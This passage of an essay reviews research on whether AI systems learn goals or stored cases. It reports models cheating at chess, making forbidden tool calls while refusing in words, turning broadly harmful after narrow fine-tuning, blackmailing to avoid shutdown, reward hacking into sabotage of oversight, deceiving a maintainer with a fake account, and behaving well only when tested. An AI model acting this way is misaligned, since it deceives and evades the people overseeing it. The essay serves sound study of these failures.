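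Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited in an important way, because the tasks had clear correct answers and they saw no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They worry that such a mismatch, if present, could account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable.

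The measure also cannot show whether a model has a goal. The model in the table's third row might be pursuing the same wrong goal in 30% of runs, yet most of its error counts as incoherent. The model from Mishra and colleagues that had learned to choose A would have an incoherence close to zero on questions where A is wrong, although it had only a stored response. The trend with reasoning length is still informative about reliability.

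### Stories about scheming

Some of the most alarming evidence about language models' goals comes from single episodes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that models *scheme*, or secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares the research behind these claims with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs.

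Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. The transcripts aren't public, so outsiders can't check what other hints the model received.

In many experiments, the prompt gives a model a goal and then describes a conflicting instruction or an unethical shortcut. If the model takes the shortcut, it may be scheming, or it may be following one of two incompatible instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If it wavers as much between the desserts as between finishing a task and letting itself be shut down, the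 wavering is not evidence of a wish to survive.

They accept some of the evidence, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program, and they think the claim that it often cheats is justified. They are less convinced by the study's decision to count unexpected moves as possible cheating, since these may just be bad moves.

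Summerfield and colleagues distinguish between what a model can do and what it tends to do. They accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, and one well-documented episode can show that a model is capable of a behaviour. To show a tendency, researchers need to count how often the behaviour occurs and find out which changes to the situation make it stop. The paper gives the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One wrong call could be a mistake, so an observer would need to see whether the player does it systematically before concluding that the player is trying to cheat.

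## Whether safety training teaches a principle or a list of cases

Finding out which changes make a behaviour stop is just as useful when the behaviour is good. Developers teach language models to behave well by training them on examples of approved responses, or by rewarding responses that people or other models rate highly. A model may learn what the approved responses have in common, such as respect for people's privacy, or it may learn only how to respond to requests like those in its training.

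Suppose a hospital's assistant has learned, from chats in English, to refuse requests for another person's medical records. The hospital then connects it to the records database and gives it longer tasks.

| What changes | If it learned the principle | If it learned cases |
|---|---|---|
| The request is in another language | Refuses | May hand over the records |
| It can query the database itself | Doesn't run the query | May refuse in words but run the query |
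| Sharing the records is one step in a long job | Stops at that step | May carry on, because no message looks like a request it learned to refuse |
| A doctor asks for their own patient's records | Helps | May refuse, because the request looks familiar |

The last row is needed because a model that refused everything would pass the other three tests.

A model that has learned the principle can still fail one of these tests. It may process the language poorly or fail to predict that a query will return private data. It may also give the principle less weight than finishing the job.

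### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version that gave the model tools, such as one for placing trade orders. A program checked every tool call against a fixed list of forbidden actions.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
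|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

False alarms explain little of this, since the program flagged at most 3.4% of runs with harmless requests. Command R's figure is low because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

A safety reminder in the prompt cut the last column's figure from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, compared with a neutral prompt. These models could evidently behave better with tools than they did by default, but the reminder may have given them a principle that training had not taught them.

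Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern in each model's activations that separates harmful chat requests from harmless ones. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, unsafe tool calls were more likely when it was weak. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of these calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. That looks more like a general tendency to hold back than an understanding of which actions are acceptable.

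In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all six, they found runs in which the model refused in words but also made a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 of the roughly 4,500 runs in which the prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised.

Some of these models may not have contradicted themselves. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that came after the tool calls, so a model could have opened some records, recognised that they were private and declined to pass them on. In a third of the runs, separate software also blocked forbidden calls, and a model that reported "I cannot" access the data might have counted as refusing. The results still show that a written refusal is poor evidence of what a model has done.

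Models often lose only some of their refusals when they are given tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals become less common once tools are available, and rarer still when the prompt tells the model to use them. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tests models that accept images, using tools raised the rate of failed refusals from 40.7% to 47.7% for open models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary ones.

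These studies test finished models, whose training may have included some tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trains models only on written refusals, then tests their decisions about tools on 296 new harmful behaviours. In three cases the training carried over, and the models still made at least 94.9% of their harmless tool calls. Results for other models were unclear. Because each model had only one training run, the results show that refusals can carry over to tools, but not how often they do.

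### Training in one language

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, measured how far refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. They took two Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed and trained them to refuse again, using examples either in English only or in 12 European languages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers in the six languages with the least training text.

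| | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| After training in English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| After training in all 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English is not enough. Their results for the larger model support this, but the smaller model did better when trained on English alone than on 12 languages. In both models, training on English examples removed most of the harmful answers in other languages, which would be unlikely if the models had learned only a list of English cases. However, the original Llama models had already had safety training, so the examples may have revived something general that the models had learned earlier. The comparison also favours the 12-language training because it used 12 times as many examples.

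Safety training may transfer less well to languages further from English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that harmful prompts in such languages produce activations only weakly connected to those associated with safe behaviour in English. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

### Narrow training with wide effects

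Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in ways that go far beyond those examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*. They describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with a program that had a security flaw and no warning about it.

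The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o never gave harmful answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three comparisons narrow down the cause:

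- Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough.
- The same insecure code did not produce it when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not become harmful in the same broad way.

A hypothetical example illustrates why the user's request could matter so much. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant in a conversation is malicious. A malicious assistant hides a flaw in half its programs, while a well-meaning one leaves a flaw in 1%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds by 50, so after two flawed programs the odds that the assistant is malicious are 2,500 to 999. If the user had asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the odds would not change. Training does not perform this exact calculation,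 but the same code can imply different things about whoever wrote it, depending on whether the user asked for the flaw.

The fine-tuned models also learned the wide lesson only partly. They usually still refused openly harmful requests, and most of their answers to the test questions were harmless. They gave harmful answers more often when told to answer in a format like that of the training examples. A model that had simply adopted the principle of doing harm would show none of these limits. Betley and colleagues distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers serve no single outcome.

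### Competing explanations

One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they first train on, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. They compared the network's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

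Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues infer that the broad misbehaviour was easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represented it.

Later experiments complicate the account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The model may need to see the assistant behaving badly to become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that suppressing a persona pattern during one type of fine-tuning cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while suppressing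 a random pattern left it at 4.4%. In another experiment, pushing the model away from the persona throughout training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how fast a model learned during fine-tuning, hoping it would learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. None of their runs clearly reduced misalignment while fitting the training data equally well. Learning only the narrow task may be harder for a network than learning to be broadly misaligned.

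The size of the effect is uncertain because researchers usually measure it with a few questions and have another model judge the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding those on the same subject as the fine-tuning. It tested eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, 12 of which had a matching dataset with the same prompts but good answers. The matching datasets caused almost no misalignment, so the test prompts alone do not explain the effect. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, which is hard to reconcile with a single "evil" setting.

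Recovery is also harder to interpret than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models also recovered almost at once, but largely because the good examples differed in length from the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

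### Learning to exploit a flawed reward

A developer would rarely train a model on insecure code on purpose, but may well reward bad behaviour by accident. In *reward hacking*, a system earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success, for example by writing a program that detects the tests instead of solving the problem. Domingues and colleagues list MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) among the studies in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment. That study matters because the hacking happened in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training developers use for real products.

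Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect. Their models learned to exploit rewards on real coding tasks and became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Testing only for villainous remarks would have missed this. Deceiving whoever checks the work is also a more natural extension of cheating on tests than praising dictators is.

### Examples and reasons

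If an example can teach a model more than the action it shows, explaining the reason for the action might help the model learn the intended lesson. Anthropic took this approach in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which it uses to train its models. The constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

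Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly with fictional situations that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, the model is about to be shut down and discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models failed such tests mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

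Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Further training | Amount | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
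| The same kind of situations, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples always resists the temptation, and the rows differ mainly in how much it explains its values. Equalising the number of examples gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference in results. The last row is stronger evidence that the training taught a general principle. In those examples a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so a model that had memorised the cases would have had no stored action to repeat when it faced a dilemma itself and could act.

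Good test results from narrow training were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the tests and almost never committed blackmail in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of other improvements. To get the better examples, the researchers prompted a model to be honest, open about its uncertainty and respectful of rules, then removed those instructions before training. The advice was also rewritten in a final step to match the constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewrite may have improved the advice as well as the explanations. A cleaner test would keep each piece of advice and delete only the reasons for it.

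Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one comparison. The models seemed to learn more than how to recite the documents, because those that remembered more of the constitution also tended to commit less blackmail. But some of the good behavior apparently depended on the model playing a particular character, which it did not always do. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

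Making the training chats more varied by adding descriptions of tools also produced a small but significant improvement on the tests, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. One would expect this if the earlier training had tied good conduct partly to the chat format.

Safety training may not always need long explanations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, working as an automated researcher, brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the alignment scores of Anthropic's production models with just over 2,000 training examples from simple templates or public datasets. But Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions to find this one, and picking the highest-scoring of many attempts tends to favour whatever suits the tests.

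Developers also cannot assume that training a model on one value will strengthen other values with similar written descriptions. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values. Similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the activations that the values produced in the model before training was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89.

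### Approval as the shared feature

Approved answers may be honest, kind and lawful, but all they are certain to share is a grader's approval. Pleasing the grader is therefore a possible proxy, like reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

Occasional grader mistakes make this proxy harder to remove than the one in CoinRun. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the grader prefers a convincing wrong answer to an honest one in 30 of them. A model that is always honest earns approval 970 times, while a model that always gives the answer the grader prefers earns it 1,000 times. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels penalised agents that ignored it, but the 30 questions that distinguish honesty from approval-seeking reward approval-seeking.

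Training does not have to produce a model that seeks approval. Seeking approval requires some ability to predict what the grader will like, and honesty may be easier to learn, particularly for a network already trained on a lot of text about honest people. A model could also learn a mixture of the two.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings, raised this worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Geoffrey Hinton called the method a temporary fix, because it gives AI systems an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people. Christiano's example came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then created a fake second user to persuade a human maintainer that the code was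 acceptable. One episode cannot show whether the agent was pursuing a score or the solution to the challenge, but a model that is honest in chat can evidently still deceive people in a longer task.

Christiano also said that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He added that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. A model that has learned a principle and a model that seeks approval should both behave well in a test they recognise. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs situations where the model believes the grader would approve of the wrong answer or will never see the answer.

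Better graders would reduce the number of cases that reward the wrong answer. Dwarkesh Patel, summarising the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), writes that Christiano expects this to help for the next few generations of models. Training on reasons still requires better graders, because a grader can also approve an explanation that merely sounds principled. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards if its training encourages that.

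## What the difference implies for AI risk

A system that pursues approval, reward or the end of a corridor may do little harm in the tasks its developers test, but people worry about what it would do if it were far more capable. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah calls a common form of this worry the Misspecified Goal argument. In this argument, very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong.

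The argument needs several premises, and a system of stored cases would fail most of them.

| Premise | A system that replays stored cases |
|---|---|
| It stays competent in new situations | Only if they closely resemble old ones |
| Its actions there serve some outcome | No, they repeat what worked before |
| Its developers did not intend that outcome | It may have stored bad actions, but it pursues no outcome |
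| The outcome depends on events long after the current task | No |
| It can work out that shutdown or a lack of resources would get in the way | It may be able to say so, but it does not act on this |
| It can overcome people's attempts to stop it | Only with methods it has stored, and only while they still work |

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin meets the first three premises but not the others, so goal misgeneralisation in games supports only part of the argument.

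Shah points out that to predict an agent will resist shutdown is to predict its behaviour in a new situation. Suppose a technician comes to switch off the parcel robot for the first time. A robot that replays routes has no stored response, so it carries on as usual and the technician switches it off. A robot that plans to deliver as many parcels as possible, and understands what the technician is about to do, has a reason to get away, since it can't deliver anything once it is off.

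Many different goals would give an agent a reason to stay on. Suppose that switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. The agent prefers to be off only in the six rankings that put the switched-off outcome first, and in the other 18 it has a reason to stay on. Money and computing power are also useful for many goals because they bring more outcomes within reach.

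Nobody picks an AI system's goal at random, so this count is not the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. Developers may manage to give it a goal that includes obeying the off switch, or one that ends with the current task. But the example shows that an agent can have a reason to seek survival or power without valuing either for its own sake.

Shah accepts the argument for systems that have goals, but doubts that an intelligent system must have one. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods, and observers may likewise describe a system as pursuing a goal mainly because they don't know how it works. Such a description is least reliable in extreme situations, which are the ones the argument is about.

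### Harm without a goal

A system without a goal of its own can still do great harm. It can cause accidents by repeating an action in situations where that action no longer fits. It can also reproduce a harmful sequence from its training data, such as the steps of a network break-in, when something in its surroundings resembles the original case. People can also misuse such a system. A lookup table of working cyberattacks has no goal, but a criminal who uses it can choose the target and try another entry when the first attack fails.

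People can usually stop a replayed attack by fixing the weakness it relies on, whereas a planner whose attack is blocked will look for another way to reach its goal. A system that only replays cases also has no goal that hiding its mistakes would serve. Both differences make its failures easier to correct than a planner's, provided the first failure isn't catastrophic.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned, and they expect accidental failures of this kind to be relatively more important. A blog post about their work gives the hypothetical example of an AI that is meant to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Averaging several answers reduces such errors. In one of their tests, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. But a system that acts in the world often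 cannot undo an action and try again.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence shows little about dangerous goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it would hardly ever make a mistake. Small models in one of the experiments also made consistent errors because they lacked ability, which isn't evidence that they were pursuing a different goal. The researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and had overstated the implications in places, especially for superintelligence. Their results are still a reason to expect accidents on long tasks, but don't make competent pursuit of a wrong goal unlikely.

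### Whether long and novel tasks favour goals

A parcel robot that serves 50 rooms by stored routes needs 2,450 of them, one for each pair of start and destination. A robot that can search a map can work out all of these routes, including new ones when a corridor closes. A six-month research project presents far more situations than 50 rooms do, and many of them have never occurred before, so no list of stored responses could cover them.

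The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that training on varied problems will therefore tend to produce *general-purpose search*, a process that accepts any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. Such a process need not compare complete plans one by one. Someone planning a trip to the shops may find a free hour first and choose the shop afterwards. A program solving a maze can use the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, to decide which passages to try first. The same shortcut works when the goal is a different exit. The process can also solve smaller problems within a large one by calling itself with a different goal.

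Wentworth adds that training favours compact solutions. If a solution uses only some of a network's weights, the others can take many different values without disrupting it, so more combinations of weights produce that solution.

Shah thinks the argument underrates heuristics, which need much less computation than search. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the process that proposed those plans has already done most of the selection. After an exchange with Wentworth, Shah agreed that a system built around general search was plausible, but he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

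*Searching for Goals* looked for a redirectable search process in a small reinforcement learning agent. It found goal-dependent reflexes, which the researchers could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that they could redirect. The Sokoban network does make long plans, so training can produce more than reflexes, though its planning is specialised for one game.

### Clean and messy goals

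The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two ways a system might pursue goals. In *clean* goal-directedness, one part of the system contains the goal, and a general engine of knowledge and reasoning pursues whatever goal that part contains. In *messy* goal-directedness, the pursuit emerges from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and the system's goals are hard to separate from its skills and beliefs.

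Carlsmith links messy goals to what philosophers call "sphexish" behaviour, after *Sphex*, a wasp said to keep repeating the same routine when an experimenter interferes with it. He treats this as a matter of degree and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can reason through a task they have never done before, but they also sometimes reach into a biscuit tin without having decided to.

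Carlsmith expects varied training environments to favour explicit reasoning, and a need for speed in a narrow range of environments to favour heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons about every trade, although the same instincts might fail in another market. Even somewhat superhuman AI systems may therefore remain partly sphexish. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because humans are messy too and still seek power.

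Messiness might make *schemers* less likely. These especially worrying systems behave well in training because doing so will help them pursue some other goal later. If a schemer's goal and skills were cleanly separate, it could do its training tasks about as well as a system that cared about them. To show why this may fail, Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who take jobs on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred would probably do it better, since horror at the conditions would distract Bob. A messy schemer's goal might similarly interfere with its work, and training would then favour other systems.

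### What training strengthens

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's behaviour as the combined effect of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions. An example is a computation that makes a robot pick up any rubbish nearby. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions.

Suppose a system has separate habits for writing code, answering questions and booking flights, and a weak general tendency to do whatever will earn reward. Training may then introduce a new kind of task to which none of these habits apply. If the system can tell which action will earn reward, the general tendency favours that action, and training strengthens the tendency. The same happens with each further kind of task, so training on varied tasks favours general motives over task-specific ones.

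But the variety that matters here is in what training rewards. If developers use only a few reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough, however many tasks there are. Narrow motives are also faster to act on, because the system doesn't have to work out how an action serves a distant end. General motives, however, may take less of the network to represent. The behavioral selection model doesn't determine which of these effects is stronger. It also leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* suggests might turn out to be the main cause of those motives.

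Supporters of *shard theory* see learned values as many such influences, each active in certain contexts. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei similarly rejects the assumption that an AI model must have a single, narrow goal. He thinks models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they first train on.

In their dialogue, Gillen and MacDermott both accept that many influences can still add up to goal pursuit, but they disagree about where it would stop. Their example is an AI that can carry out a new six-month research project and runs short of computing power. It could look for other machines, find some on a server it has no right to use, and search for a password. MacDermott thinks that an AI trained on human research might never consider this, because its habits combine into goal pursuit only within research. Gillen replies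 that any truly new project would contain more than ten steps that are less like the training data than this one, so an AI able to take those steps should be able to take this one too.

Gillen's reply is persuasive about what systems can do, and the recent AI proofs of famous open problems make it harder to argue that learned skills stay close to familiar examples. The reply is less persuasive about what systems are inclined to do, because a system that can find the password may still have learned not to look for it. Training on long and novel tasks is therefore a good reason to expect systems to adapt their plans to each task, but a much weaker reason to expect a single goal to govern everything they do.

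### When ability travels further than good conduct

Some researchers fear that in new situations an AI will keep its abilities but lose its learned restraint. Gillen expects a system's planning to override many of its trained habits. He and MacDermott discuss an AI that has learned to favour one scientist's style of research. Gillen suggests that after six months it might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, treat this as a problem and practise having them. A reluctance to use other people's computers could disappear in the same way if it was only a habit and not something the system cared about.

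A difference in feedback could widen the gap. In new surroundings, an agent can correct many mistakes of skill without anyone's help, but somebody has to notice its bad conduct before it is corrected. For example, if the hospital assistant misunderstands the records database, its query fails and it can try again, but it gets no error when it sends private records to the wrong person.

A list of prohibitions is also less reliable against a system that plans. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful ways to finish a job, and a list forbids 990 of them. A system that stumbles on one of the 1,000 at random will find a gap in the list 1% of the time. A planner that needs one of them to succeed, but avoids whatever the list forbids, will keep looking until it finds one of the other ten. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need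 to be?* acknowledges it as a standard concern about relying on prohibitions to restrain a system that also has long-term goals.

The experiments so far only partly support the fear that a model's skills will generalise further than its good conduct. Several open models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out when they had tools, so their skill with tools had generalised further than their restraint. But training Claude on advice about other people's dilemmas improved its conduct when it faced dilemmas itself. So good conduct can also generalise beyond the training cases, as bad conduct does in emergent misalignment.

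### Why a good goal is better than a list

The flexibility that makes an agent with a wrong goal dangerous would also be valuable in an agent with the right goal. For example, a hospital assistant that aims to protect patients' privacy could notice a threat that nobody had thought to include in a list of requests to refuse.

Privacy alone would be the wrong goal for an assistant if it led the assistant to withhold records from a doctor in an emergency. The main reason to consider alternatives to goal-directed systems is that the right goal is hard to choose and instil. Shah suggests systems that plan only a day at a time while people set the longer-term direction, or systems that remain unsure of the goal and ask when their options differ greatly. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he finds it intuitively plausible that a system with the right goal would avoid human mistakes because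 it wouldn't have to rely on people, but he isn't convinced.

A clean goal might also be easier to correct. Wentworth proposes that researchers who could read a network well enough should find its search process and point it at a goal of their choice. This only works if the network has such a process, and Shah thinks it probably won't. Heuristics that suit the old goal may be useless for the new one. A chess program's judgement of which positions lead to a win would help little if its new goal were to keep as many pawns as possible.

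### What a passed test supports

Suppose a system completes 3,000 safety tests without a serious failure, and the tests are a fair sample of the situations it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have only a 5% chance of passing them all, so its developers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. How confident they can be about situations the tests don't represent depends on what the system has learned.

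| What the system learned | What the 3,000 passes support | A change that could expose a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Good conduct in very similar cases | A new start or a blocked route |
| Heuristics | Good conduct while the regularities they rely on hold | Breaking one regularity at a time |
| The intended goal | Good conduct in new situations that the system understands | Situations that are harder to understand |
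| A goal that coincides with it in the tests | Good conduct while the two goals coincide | Making the goals conflict |
| A goal that passing the tests serves | Good conduct while misbehaving would not pay | Higher stakes, or no apparent oversight |

Changing the route to a goal shows whether the system adapts. Success is a sign of ability, but the system would need the same ability to pursue a wrong goal. Changing the goal reveals more about what the system is trying to achieve. For example, testers can tell an assistant halfway through a job that nobody wants the result any more and see whether it stops.

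Changing the stakes means varying what the system could gain by misbehaving and how likely it seems that anyone would find out. *The behavioral selection model* describes an "honest test", in which developers credibly promise a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that pursues reward should accept, even though it knows the developers will then try to remove this tendency. A schemer should refuse, because accepting would make it less likely to be deployed. A system with the intended goal should also refuse, so a refusal does not distinguish the best case from the worst.

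Choosing between candidate models by their test results can make this problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the models a company might train have the intended goal and pass its tests 90% of the time. Another 60% are mixtures of habits that pass 20% of the time, and 10% are schemers that always pass. About 55% of the models that pass have the intended goal, but 20% are schemers, double their original share. If the company repeatedly adjusts the training until a model passes, the model may also learn to behave well specifically in tests. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

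Testers also can't try out the most important case directly. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. A system must turn down a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe the first time it gets one, and nobody can safely give it that opportunity as a test. Testers can stage a fake opportunity, but a more capable system is more likely to recognise that it is fake.

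Evidence from inside the network could help here, because a system has much less control over its activations than over its answers. But if developers train a model until a probe no longer detects bad motives, the activations may change so that the probe misses them, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Keeping the probe out of training avoids this problem, although developers still have to show that it measures what they think it does.
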